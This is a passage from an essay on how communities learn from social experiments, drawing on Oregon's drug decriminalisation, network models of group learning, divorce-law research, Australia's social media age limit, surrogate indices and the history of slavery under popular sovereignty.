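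Comparing Oregon with other states can solve this problem only if the comparison accounts for when fentanyl reached each state. In a state where fentanyl arrived in 2015, for example, the steepest rise in deaths might have ended by 2021. Deaths could then have risen faster in Oregon than in that state even if Oregon had kept its old law.

Researchers reached different conclusions about whether the measure increased overdose deaths. The economist Noah Spencer (2023) compared Oregon with a combination of other states and estimated that the measure caused 182 additional deaths in 2021. Spruha Joshi and colleagues (2023) used a similar method and found no clear effect in the first year. Michael Zoorob and colleagues (2024) used police drug seizure records to estimate when fentanyl spread through each state's supply. After accounting for that spread, they found no association between the measure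 and fatal overdoses.

The last study is the most convincing because it measures the main rival explanation directly. But only one state adopted the measure, and fentanyl arrived there at almost the same time, so even a careful analysis could miss a moderate effect in either direction. Three years may also have been too short a trial, since new treatment services had barely started and some social reforms, such as easier divorce, have looked different after a decade than they did at first.

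Better data on deaths would not settle whether Oregon was right to decriminalise drugs. Some supporters believed that the state should not punish people for what they do to their own bodies, and could accept some additional deaths without giving up that belief. Some opponents cared most about using parks and pavements without meeting people taking drugs, which a count of overdoses does not measure. Politicians in other states now cite Oregon as proof that decriminalisation kills people, which goes far beyond the evidence.

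## Does the learning need slow and local communication?

Other states heard about Oregon's overdose deaths long before researchers had worked out how many of them fentanyl had caused. If decriminalising drugs is a mistake, the early news kept those states from repeating it. But if Oregon was mainly unlucky in its timing, the news may have discouraged the trials that could have shown this. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this problem, and psychologists have run related experiments on groups of people. Some results suggest that a group can learn more reliably when its members hear less from one another.

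### The two-armed bandit

In a two-armed bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" (slang for a slot machine), a player can pull either of two arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. The player gets evidence about an arm's rate only by pulling it, so learning more about the arm that looks worse means risking money on it.

In the version closest to social experiments, everyone already knows how well one of the options works. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who published a general form of the model in 1998, compared it to African farmers who know what their usual crop yields and are deciding whether to plant a new seed. Growing the usual crop teaches them nothing about the seed, so if they all give up on the seed after a few bad harvests, they get no more evidence and may never discover their mistake. A community that returns to an old custom after a disappointing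 trial of a new one is in much the same position.

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used this model to ask how much scientists should know about one another's results. Each member of a group starts with some degree of belief that the new option is better. In every round, members use whichever option they think is better. They then revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of the members they are in contact with, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability given new evidence. The process stops when everyone is almost certain that the new option is better, or when everyone has gone back to the old one.

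Zollman illustrates the danger with four medical researchers, but the example also works with four towns, A to D, considering a new rule. Only C and D think the rule is more likely than not to be an improvement, so only they try it. Suppose the rule is better, and that a trial of a better rule gives a favourable result 60 per cent of the time, while a trial of a worse one does so 40 per cent of the time. There is then a 16 per cent chance that C and D both get unfavourable results. The table shows how confident each town would be, after two such results, that the new rule is better.

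| Town | Before the trials | After hearing both results | After seeing only its own result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% (no trial) |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% (no trial) |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

Each unfavourable result multiplies a town's odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D still favours the rule after one such result, but not after two. So if the towns share their results, all four give up a better rule after a single round. If D had not heard from C, it would have tried again and might have corrected the error.

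Now suppose the trials continue. If the towns share every result, they all have the same evidence, so D, the keenest town, is the last to give up the rule. D gives up if unfavourable results ever outnumber favourable ones by two, and the chance of that is (0.4/0.6)², or 44 per cent. If each town sees only its own results, D still has a 44 per cent chance of giving up, and C, which gives up once unfavourable results are one ahead, has a 67 per cent chance. The chance that both give up is only 30 per cent. Otherwise at least one of them builds up a long record of success, which will convince the other towns when they see it.

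Keeping the results apart leaves A and B under the worse rule until C or D tells them what it has found. If the new rule is actually bad, towns that share everything will drop it after ten trials on average, in fewer than five rounds. Towns that share nothing will need 15 trials on average, and D will live under the bad rule for about ten rounds.

### Fewer links, slower and safer

Zollman simulated larger groups with random starting beliefs, in a world where the new option was always better, and compared three networks. In a cycle, members sit in a ring and hear only from the neighbour on either side. A wheel is a cycle in which one member is also in contact with everyone. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. At the sizes he tried, the cycle settled on the better option most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster.

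Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six members. Networks with a smaller share of their possible links succeeded more often, and this share predicted success better than any other common measure. Among the networks of six, the success rate varied only between about 80 and 90 per cent, but the slowest network took more than three times as long as the fastest. He says there is no general answer to whether the extra reliability is worth the extra time.

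Sparse networks do better because unlucky results reach fewer members. When the new option gave disappointing results, about four times as many members switched away from it in a complete network of six as in the most reliable network of that size. When only one member was still trying the new option, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody trying it in the next round.

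Bala and Goyal had found something similar in an infinitely long line of people who each watch their two neighbours. Under mild assumptions, the line is certain to find the better option. This is no longer certain if everyone also watches the same small "royal family", because the family's bad luck can mislead them all. Zollman blames the number of links rather than their unequal distribution, because in his simulations the complete network, which has no royal family, did worse than the wheel. If he is right, the royal family result is not specifically a warning against paying too much attention to a few prominent countries.

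A group needs what Zollman later called transient diversity, meaning variety that lasts long enough for the group to test the options and then gives way to agreement. In a 2010 paper he applied the idea to stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study by the physician E. D. Palmer found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers stopped considering bacteria as a cause of ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the bacterial explanation in the early 1980s, and they were right. If fewer researchers had known about Palmer's study, some might have kept looking for bacteria.

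In the model, more contact can do harm only when the new option is better. If the old option is better, the group always returns to it in the end, and more contact gets it there sooner. The case for slow communication is therefore strongest if, as Mill thought, societies are more likely to stifle good experiments than to prolong bad ones.

### How hard does the problem have to be?

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeats Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings. In Zollman's version, the old option works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, and each member who chooses the new option tries it 1,000 times per round. Members know that the new option's success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. The better option is extremely hard to identify, because the results of 1,000 trials will favour it barely more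 than half the time.

When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the new option's success rate to 51 per cent, the advantage of the cycle over the complete network fell to about two percentage points in groups of six. At 53 per cent it disappeared. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 trials favours the new option about 97 per cent of the time, so a group hardly needs protection from bad luck. Larger groups also needed less protection. With 100 members and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better option in 99.12 per cent of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. The cycle removed the remaining risk of less than one per cent, but took 1,977 rounds, almost 100 times as long.

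Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that communities should not try to communicate less. Whether that would help depends on how different the options are, which is what the community is trying to find out. The community could improve its chances with much less delay by collecting more data, adding more researchers, or having some members test an option they think is probably worse.

This is good advice for a laboratory, but harder for a state to follow. Social experiments usually involve few communities, each of which may have only one result to report, and the effect of a new rule can be small compared with everything else going on. A state can't repeat Measure 110 a thousand times to get more data. So Zollman's result, though it holds only in narrow settings, may apply to many of the questions societies face. Even in those settings, other features of the group matter. Rosenstock and colleagues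 cite a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which more contact becomes helpful once members often explore on their own, because the group no longer needs slow communication to keep an option under trial.

Large groups can also communicate too little. *Group problem solving* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2024) simulated groups of three to 96 members choosing between options that worked 50 and 49 per cent of the time. After 2,000 rounds, having fewer links was better only in groups of up to eight. Groups of 12 or more did best with about 35 per cent of the possible links, because with fewer, the better option did not spread in time. With 10,000 rounds, having fewer links was better in groups of up to 12, and larger groups did best with around 20 per cent of the possible links.

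In their groups of 48 with the fewest possible links, about 80 per cent of the members typically ended up using the better option. With 78 per cent of the possible links, the average was about the same, but all 48 members ended up using the better option in three quarters of the runs and the worse option in the rest. Members of these well-connected groups would see complete agreement either way, so it would not tell them whether they were right. The sparse groups always had some members using the worse option, but almost never all of them. A society cannot rerun its history, so this may be a reason to accept some lasting disagreement.

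Jonard and colleagues also divided 96 members into clusters, with many links within each cluster and few between them. Clusters of 12 to 24 did best when the simulation redirected about a tenth of the links to members chosen at random, most of whom belonged to other clusters. A cluster could then settle on the wrong option without leading the others to do the same, and later learn from a cluster that had done better. This is fairly close to the arrangement Mill admired in Europe.

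### Other ways to keep an option under trial

Slow communication helps in these models only because it keeps people trying different things, and other causes can do that too. Zollman surveys the field in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) and finds no simple relation between how people are connected and how accurate their beliefs become. There is no general answer even to whether more connections are good or bad. He does find consistent support for trying different things when problems are hard, but little benefit from it when they are easy.

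Some of the causes he lists are usually considered vices. People with unreasonably strong initial opinions keep testing an option after others have given up. Gabriel and O'Connor found in a 2024 model that a moderate amount of confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against one's own view, can help a group for the same reason. Wu (2023) modelled a society in which a dominant group ignores the results of a marginalised group, which listens to everybody. The dominant group has less information, so it tries more options for longer. The marginalised group learns from all these trials and more often ends up with the right belief. This does not justify ignoring people, and in some runs the dominant group never gives up the worse option.

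All these causes do harm if they are too strong, because the disagreement becomes lasting and the group splits into camps that no longer learn from each other. They also leave people ignorant of evidence they could have used. It would be better to share the results and deliberately keep testing an unpopular option. The obstacle is free-riding, as it is for trials by American states. A government or foundation could reserve some of its money for options that most experts doubt. But somebody would still have to live under the doubtful rule, which would be hard to justify unless they were willing. The best candidates are probably people who still believe in the rule, such as a religious community that wants to go on living differently.

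### What groups of people do

Most of the experiments on human groups use puzzles with many possible solutions. Psychologists picture the solutions as points on a landscape, where height represents quality. On a smooth landscape with one peak, anyone who keeps making small improvements will reach the top. A rugged landscape has many peaks, so a group that copies its most successful member may get stuck on a low one, where every small change makes the solution worse.

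In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had people guess numbers and receive a score for each guess. People could see the guesses and scores of their neighbours in the network. Members of a group tended to settle on similar guesses even when a different guess would have scored just as well. According to Newswise, fully connected groups did best on simple problems. On harder ones, the best groups were "small worlds", in which people mostly saw their neighbours' guesses but had a few distant connections.

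In a larger experiment, *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Mason and Watts ran 256 online sessions in which groups of 16 people searched a map for the most rewarding spot. Networks that spread information quickly did better, even though the map was designed to have the features that should favour slow networks. Zollman's survey lists this among the experiments in which limiting information can help, but the experiment's main result was the opposite.

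*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) offers an explanation. On Mason and Watts's map, a player could jump from any spot to any other, so a group stuck on a low peak could escape with one lucky guess. Technologies usually develop differently because each invention depends on earlier ones, so a lucky guess could not have produced the steam engine before pumps and boilers existed.

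To imitate this, Derex and Boyd asked 144 students in Montpellier to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. The students worked in 24 groups of six and had 72 tries each. They began with six ingredients, which they could combine three at a time in 56 ways. Two of these combinations each unlocked a new ingredient, and these began two separate lines of discovery, A and B. After the third discovery in each line, the students could progress only by combining the two lines.

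In half of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each try. Each of the other groups consisted of three pairs. For the first 36 tries, players in these groups saw only their partner's results. After that, individual players made short visits to other pairs. The table gives the share of groups in each condition that reached the third discovery.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
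|---|---|---|
| Reached it in line A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Reached it in line B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Reached it in both lines | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups were ahead at first. Someone found a good ingredient, the others soon copied it, and the whole group continued along the same line because switching to the start of the other line would have lowered their scores. On average, they stopped improving their remedy after only 35 tries. Separation did not guarantee variety, though. In three of the partly connected groups, all the pairs happened to follow the same line, so they had nothing to combine when they met.

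Derex and Boyd built a world in which progress required two lines of development, so their experiment does not measure how often the real world is like that. They also made copying easy. Outside the laboratory, a small isolated group can lose skills when the few people who have them die, so Derex and Boyd expect an intermediate amount of contact to be best.

The timing of contact matters as well as the amount. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) gave groups of three people 17 rounds to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. Some could see the other two players' routes after every round, some only every third round, and some never.

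| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 |

Groups with occasional contact found the shortest route more often than groups with constant contact. They also found it slightly more often than groups with no contact. That difference could be due to chance, but their average route was clearly better than that of the groups with no contact. Even the player with the best route gained from seeing worse ones, because a poor route can contain a good stretch that the leader has missed. In groups with constant contact, the other routes had become too similar to the leader's to help much.

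In further trials, players could reload their own best route with one click. They tried fewer new routes, and the advantage of occasional contact disappeared. All three kinds of group found the shortest route in 38 to 39 per cent of trials. Easy access to their own best route reduced players' exploration much as watching other people did. This suggests that separating communities will not produce much variety if each one keeps doing what has worked for it before.

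These players were volunteers solving small puzzles, but there is some evidence from experts. Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which data scientists built statistical models, and the groups with slower communication networks found better solutions.

Two studies help explain why the experiments disagree. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* describes a 2016 study by Barkoczi and Galesic, who found that the best network depends on how people copy. If they copy the most successful member, slow networks do better, because fast ones bring everyone to the same solution too soon. If they adopt the most common solution, fast networks do better. In the model in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), sparse networks are best for people who mainly copy one another, and dense ones are best for people who combine their different perspectives to find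 solutions none of them could have found alone. Well-connected groups can get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later. By this reasoning, a meeting where towns work on a common problem may increase the number of good ideas, even though a league table of towns would reduce it.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory, because such processes can take longer than a researcher's career. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review article, discusses the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa who live in separate camps with occasional exchange between them. They use 32 medicinal plants, though no single person in the study knew them all. This fits the idea that partial contact helps knowledge accumulate, but does not show that the BaYaka would know less if their camps met more often.

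Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes Bret Beheim's analysis of 400 years of opening moves in the board game Go. The variety of openings grew as more people took up the game, then collapsed with globalisation, online play and superhuman Go programs, even though there were more players than ever. That may be a loss, or players may have found the best openings. Go players can at least check whether a neglected opening wins games.

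### From puzzles to moral questions

Everyone in these models and experiments judges success in the same way. A shorter route is shorter for all three players, and an unfavourable trial lowers every town's odds by the same factor. People who disagree about morals often share no such measure, as in the argument over Oregon's drug law. Towns with different standards can still learn from a report of what happened, because each can judge the facts by its own standard. They will learn much less if a city announces only that its experiment failed. The better option may also differ between towns, and then some of them will reach the wrong conclusion if the network brings them all to agreement.

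Communities often see only which option others have chosen, which is even less than a verdict. Economists study this with a game in which people guess whether a bag contains more red or more blue marbles. Each person privately draws a few marbles and then announces a guess, which everyone later in line hears. In an example from Zollman's survey, you are fourth in line and draw two blue marbles and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two red marbles, and the second probably did not draw three blue ones. You should therefore say "red" too, and so should the people behind you. The whole group can end up agreeing on the wrong answer even though its members together drew enough marbles to find the right one.

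In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices even when their own evidence points the other way. This could account for some of the later adoptions of women's suffrage. Slowing communication would be a clumsy remedy, because the problem is that people see choices without the reasons for them. It would be better for communities to publish the results of their choices. In experiments, people sometimes rely on their own evidence more than they should according to the theory, which gives those who choose after them more information.

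The models also assume that reports are honest. Holman and Bruner (2015) added members to Zollman's kind of network who wanted only to persuade the others of their view. Rosenstock and colleagues report that better-connected groups then did better than sparse ones. A town with twenty neighbours can compare their accounts, which a town that hears only from one dishonest neighbour cannot do. Owen's reports on New Lanark and interest groups' publicity for their model laws both came from people with a stake in success. Where such reports are common, cutting communication to protect people from bad luck will leave them more exposed to propaganda.

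Separation does not help against an error that every community shares. The models treat each trial's errors as independent, so a town that has bad luck can be rescued by another that has better luck. Slaveholding societies were often far apart but shared the same bias, and what they lacked was communication with the people they had enslaved. (The models also let every member see the results of each round at once, while the effects of a new marriage law may take decades to appear.)

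Finally, members of Zollman's groups switch as soon as they think the other option is probably better, and few communities do this on moral questions. The men of Appenzell Innerrhoden did not, and American legislatures now often follow their party instead. In such cases the variety lasts, but the results of the experiments have little effect on what communities do.

The clusters in Jonard and colleagues' simulation are therefore a less comforting model of the world than they first appear. Jackson and Medvedev's survey results suggest that the world may be turning into regional blocs, which would look somewhat like those clusters. But the simulated clusters did well because their members believed the results that reached them from other clusters and changed what they did. Regions that regard one another's experience as foreign propaganda would still differ, but they wouldn't learn from each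 other.

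## How long does the evidence take to arrive?

Limited communication can keep communities trying different practices, but they also need time to see how those practices turn out. The evidence lag is the time between adopting a practice and when the effects that matter for judging it become visible. Slow spread helps communities learn only if it is slow compared with this lag. If a practice's main effects take two centuries to appear, even a century of gradual spread is too fast for people to judge it before it has spread. But a year may be plenty of time if the effects are plain within a month.

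### How many communities can still choose?

Many new practices spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few communities remain to adopt them. The simplest such curve is the logistic, in which the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by the same factor every year. This ratio rises 81-fold while adoption goes from 10 to 90 per cent. If 1 per cent of communities have the option at the start, then when the evidence arrives:

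adopters / non-adopters = (1/99) × 81^(L/T)

L is the evidence lag, and T is the number of years adoption takes to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. Only the ratio of L to T affects the result. The table is based on an assumed lag of ten years, counted from when adoption reaches 1 per cent.

| Years from 10% to 90% adoption | Lag divided by those years | Communities still without the option when the evidence arrives |
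|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25 | 97% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 10 | 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.004% |

With 200 countries, 0.004 per cent is about a hundredth of one country, so in practice no country is left to use the evidence before deciding. But if the evidence took nine months instead of ten years, 97 per cent would still be without the option, even at the fastest speed in the table.

This curve is an illustration, not a forecast. Its starting point matters little, since starting from one community in a thousand would still leave only 0.04 per cent without the option in the last row. The assumption that every community eventually adopts the option matters far more. If a tenth would refuse whatever happened, at least a tenth would remain without it at any speed of adoption. The curve also assumes that nobody reacts to partial evidence and that nobody reverses course. A disaster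 in the first year would presumably put others off, though a harm that builds up slowly would not. A community that learns late can sometimes still correct its mistake. Oregon, for example, made drug possession a crime again after about three years. Reversal is harder when the option has changed the people or institutions that would have to give it up.

Fast spread also makes the evidence worse. If every country adopts a law within three years, researchers studying its effects in the tenth year will have no country without the law to compare against.

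### Which delays can computing shorten?

Part of the lag is the time researchers need to collect the records, work out how to analyse them and publish the results. Better computing, including AI, can shorten all of this. The rest is the time the effects take to appear, which computing can't shorten. Researchers have to wait 36 years to observe what a four-year-old will earn at forty. Courts and schools need years to adapt to a new rule, and people who grew up under the old one need time to get used to it.

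Research on American divorce law gives a rough idea of how long each part of the delay can be. Most of the states that let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent had done so by 1976, so by about 1986 they had ten years of experience with the change. The study that first traced its effects year by year appeared in 2006. Faster analysis could in principle have saved nearly all of the roughly twenty years of research time, but it could not have shortened the first ten years. If AI removes the research time but also helps options spread in three years instead of forty, the lag falls from about thirty years to ten but still grows relative to the time options take to spread.

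### Divorce without consent

Before the 1970s, a spouse who wanted a divorce in most American states needed either the other's consent or proof of wrongdoing. In 1969, Governor Ronald Reagan signed California's law allowing unilateral divorce, and other states followed at different times, which gave economists a natural experiment.

*Did Unilateral Divorce Laws Raise Divorce Rates?* (Wolfers, 2006) found that divorces jumped after the reforms but that the rise largely reversed within a decade. *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same data and found that the divorce rate eventually fell below what it would have been under the old law. The paper suggests that many couples had been waiting to separate, and that the rate settled at a lower level once they had done so. A single average over all the years after reform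 hides this pattern because it shows only a small fall that is hard to tell from no change.

*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2006) used the same differences in timing to study suicide and domestic violence. The table shows its suicide estimates beside the divorce estimates of Abadie and colleagues.

| Time since the reform | Divorces per 1,000 people a year | Suicides among women |
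|---|---|---|
| 3–4 years | About 0.3 higher | 1.5% lower (could easily be chance) |
| 9–10 years | Slightly lower | 10% lower |
| Long run | About 0.4 lower | 19% lower |

A legislator judging the reform after three years would have seen more divorces and no clear benefit. They would probably also have blamed the law for too much of the increase, because the national divorce rate was climbing anyway, from around three per 1,000 people in the late 1960s to over five by 1980. Repeal would have seemed reasonable, but it would have ended the trial before the fall in suicides could appear.

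That fall looks like a real effect of the laws, because it began after they changed and was concentrated among women aged 25 to 65, with nothing similar among teenagers. The evidence on violence is weaker. Between surveys in 1976 and 1985, violence by husbands against wives fell by 1.7 percentage points in the reforming states and rose by 2.5 points in the others, a relative drop of about a third. But 31 of the 37 reforms came before the first survey, so most of these states have no measurement from before the change. Stevenson and Wolfers also found that about 10 per cent fewer women were murdered by their partners, but warn that this decline may have started before the laws changed.

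Other economists doubt even the divorce figures. *The Fragility of Estimated Effects of Unilateral Divorce Laws on Divorce Rates* tried different statistical methods on Wolfers's data, found his results "extremely fragile", and concluded that the laws' impact remains unclear. Hoehn-Velasco, Penglase and colleagues (2024), in *The California Effect*, report that the findings on both divorce and female suicide weaken when they leave out California, and that most of the results they re-examined are no longer statistically significant. California legalized abortion, changed its marital property rules and shortened waiting periods for divorce at about the same time as it introduced unilateral divorce. Like Owen at New Lanark, it changed too many things at once. Stevenson and Wolfers, however, say they left out each state in turn and found that no single one unduly influenced their results. The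 fall in suicides seems to merit more confidence than the exact path of divorces, but more than fifty years after California's law, economists still disagree about what such laws did.

Some effects took even longer to show. *Is Making Divorce Easier Bad for Children?* (Gruber, 2000) found that people who had lived under easier divorce as children did worse as adults on several measures, but this could not be studied until the children of the 1970s had grown up. Because the evidence arrived at different times, the reform looked bad after three years, much better after ten or fifteen, and mixed after thirty. By then the remaining question was how to weigh women's lives and safety against their children's prospects, and waiting longer would not answer it.

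Unilateral divorce also spread faster than the evidence about its effects. The first clear fall in suicides came seven or eight years after a state changed its law, or about 1977 in California. By 1976, 31 states had already changed their laws. Later researchers could compare states partly because five still had not adopted unilateral divorce when Stevenson and Wolfers wrote, and nine had allowed some form of it before the wave of reforms began.

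### From steamships to chatbots

Most technologies used to spread far more slowly than this. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and estimated in 2010 that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The average was more than a century for steamships and under twenty years for personal computers. A country that was late to adopt railways could therefore study decades of other countries' experience before laying any track.

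ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022 in most countries at once, so its lag on Comin and Hobijn's measure was close to zero. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues reported in 2025 that about a tenth of the world's adults were using it by that July. In the United States, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 39 per cent of adults under 65 were using generative AI by August 2024. Personal computers and the internet had reached only about 20 per cent two or three years after they became widely available.

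Comin and Hobijn date a technology's arrival in a country, while the surveys count individual users, and neither figure is the T in the formula. Trying a chatbot also doesn't change how a community brings up its children or settles its disputes. But once a tool is available everywhere, the practices built on it can spread as fast as people choose to adopt them, and laws are spreading somewhat faster too, at least among American states. The effects on people's lives still take as long to appear as they did before. If a school system gives AI tutors to its five-year-olds, its neighbours may all copy it within three years, but it will have to wait thirteen years to see those children leave school at eighteen.

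### Australia's age limit for social media

Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Other governments acted before they could learn anything from the results. In November 2025, before Australia's limit took effect, Denmark announced an age limit of 15 and Malaysia announced one of 16. The French National Assembly voted for a limit of 15 in January 2026, and Spain's prime minister announced a limit of 16 in February. At that point the main result from Australia was a government count of about 4.7 million accounts that platforms had removed or restricted. By late June, Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) listed Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye as advancing similar laws. France and Norway had been working on age limits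 before Australia's began, so some of this was not imitation.

The same report describes one of the first evaluations, published that month in the *British Medical Journal*. Researchers surveyed 408 adolescents before the limit and three months after it began. More than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, many through fake accounts or accounts belonging to friends and family. Daily use had fallen slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but had not changed among 12- and 13-year-olds.

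In July, Australia's internet regulator published similar findings. According to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026), account ownership among children had dropped from 52 to 42 per cent, but more than eight in ten teenagers were still on social media. Tuoi Tre News' *Most Australian teens still on social media three months after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that the regulator blamed weak age checks by the companies. Children's use of AI chatbots had not changed significantly (Holt, 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*), so there was no sign yet that they were turning to chatbots instead.

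These early results are useful to a government designing age checks. They provide almost no evidence on whether growing up without social media is better for children, because most of the children had not stopped using it. Even with perfect enforcement, finding that out would take years. The big platforms already set a minimum age of 13, so the law mainly affects children from 13 to 15. The first children to spend all three of those years under the law will turn 16 in December 2028, and any effect on their adult lives will come later still. In *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Shows Limited Early Impact* (Pandey, 2026), experts similarly say that people should judge the policy over years because it aims to change future behaviour.

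Governments that set early age limits on social media have a reasonable case for acting before the evidence is complete. If social media does serious harm, every year of waiting exposes another group of children to it, and a country can repeal an age limit more easily than it can undo harm to people who have already grown up. Because countries set different age limits and enforce them differently, researchers may also learn more than they could from Australia alone. The case for every country acting at once is weaker, because by the early 2030s researchers will need some similar countries that still have no limit for comparison.

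### Predicting the late results from the early ones

Economists can judge a policy before its long-term results arrive by using surrogates, which are early signs that stand in for a later outcome. Doctors, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine many surrogates into one prediction. They use older data that cover both the surrogates and the final outcome to learn how the two are related. Then they measure a new policy's effect on the surrogates and use it to predict the policy's effect on the final outcome.

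For instance, suppose that in past records, graduation rates were 2 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in reading. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 3 points and reading scores by 2, the index predicts that the graduation rate will rise by 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a trial whose long-term result they already knew. In the late 1980s, Riverside County in California randomly assigned welfare recipients to a programme that urged them to take any job they could find. The programme raised their employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The effect was largest early on, averaging 11.7 points over the first eighteen months. Athey and colleagues used records from three other Californian sites to estimate how early employment relates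 to later employment. They then predicted the nine-year average from the first eighteen months of Riverside data and got 6.1 points, so the method could have given a close estimate seven and a half years sooner. With only the first three months of data, they got 1.1 points, which was far too low.

The method depends on three assumptions. The trial must fairly compare people who did and did not get the policy. The early signs must capture every route by which the policy affects the final outcome, an assumption economists call surrogacy. And the link between early signs and outcome must be the same in the old data as in the new trial, which they call comparability. Without surrogacy, the same eighteen months of data from Riverside are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise, and without comparability, the range is from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point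 rise.

A new option is likely to break the last two assumptions. In an example from Athey and colleagues, past data showed that people who clicked on informative online advertisements often went on to buy, so clicks predicted sales. A misleading advertisement gets plenty of clicks from people who have no interest in the product, so the past relationship between clicks and sales no longer holds. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a worse case, the surrogate paradox, in which a change increases people's engagement with a service at first but makes them less likely to stay in the long run.

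Statisticians have found ways to relax some of the assumptions. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) allows for certain hidden causes that would otherwise distort the prediction, but it still assumes that the policy affects the later outcome only through the early signs. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) estimates the link between early signs and later outcomes from the overall results of many past experiments, which makes it less sensitive to differences between individuals. It needs at least as many past experiments as there are early measurements, and usually far more. A website that runs thousands of trials can supply that many, but no country had run a comparable trial of Australia's age limit before Australia acted.

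Unilateral divorce would have been a hard case for the method. An analyst in 1973 who had only the divorce rate as an early sign, and whose older data linked more divorce to more distress among women, would have predicted more suicides. But the law also let wives make a believable threat to leave, which could change how husbands behaved in marriages that never ended, an effect the divorce rate could not measure. Stevenson and Wolfers think this happened, because violence fell by too much for the extra divorces to explain. Divorces that one spouse could get alone also differed from those in the older data. Australia's limit raises the same difficulty, since most of what researchers know about teenagers who give up social media comes from teenagers whose friends were still using it.

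More early signs would help with both cases. The "library" of tested indices that Athey and colleagues propose would be valuable for familiar policies such as job training, but it would help less with moral judgements. For those, the outcome to predict is what people will think of a practice once they have lived with it and understood it, and the obvious early sign is what they think of it now. Anyone relying on that sign in the American South in 1955 would have predicted that most white people would never accept integrated schools.

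## Who bears the harm of an experiment, and which should be forbidden?

While a society waits for evidence about a practice, the people who have to live with it are not always the ones who chose it. In the United States, leaving the choice to each state protected slavery for more than seventy years.

### Slavery by local choice

In 1854 Congress passed the Kansas–Nebraska Act, the work of Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois. The act repealed a federal ban that had kept slavery out of the region since 1820 and let the settlers of each territory decide whether to allow slavery, a principle known as popular sovereignty. Douglas defended the principle in 1858 as respect for variety. He said that laws suited to the hills of New Hampshire would not suit the rice plantations of South Carolina, and he professed not to care whether a territory voted for or against slavery.

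Abraham Lincoln said in 1854 that a white man who governs himself is practising self-government, but when he also governs another man, "that is despotism". In South Carolina and Mississippi, slaves were more than half of the population by 1860, so a minority chose for the whole state. Slaves could not vote or leave, and nobody asked them to judge the results. A federal law of 1850 obliged people in free states to help catch those who escaped. The officer who heard a case received ten dollars for sending the person back and five for letting them go.

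Free and slave states existed side by side for decades, which should have made them easy to compare. In 1857 Hinton Helper, a white North Carolinian, used census figures to argue that slavery had made the South poorer, and Southern authorities suppressed his book. Helper mainly counted the losses of white people who owned no slaves, and he wanted to send freed slaves out of the country. Even if his comparison was accurate, it left out most of what was wrong with slavery, which was the harm to enslaved people.

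The Kansas election of March 1855 was corrupt. About 2,900 people were eligible to vote, but more than 6,000 ballots were cast because thousands of men had crossed the border from Missouri. The new legislature then set a penalty of at least two years' hard labour for saying that nobody had a right to own slaves there. Dozens of people died in the fighting that followed. Douglas's defenders could reply that later, more honest votes went heavily against slavery, and that Kansas joined the Union as a free state. But even in an honest vote, white men would have been deciding whether they could own other people.

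Central government is not necessarily safer. Local choice also let Vermont and Massachusetts end slavery decades before a national majority would have agreed to it, while the federal government was helping to catch fugitives. The people harmed had no say at either level.

### Mill and the Mormons

Mill's principle of liberty did not protect slaveholders, since they were injuring others. He even denied that people could sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that was the reason for respecting their choices. In 1862, when some of his countrymen defended the South's right to secede, he asked whether anyone had consulted the slaves.

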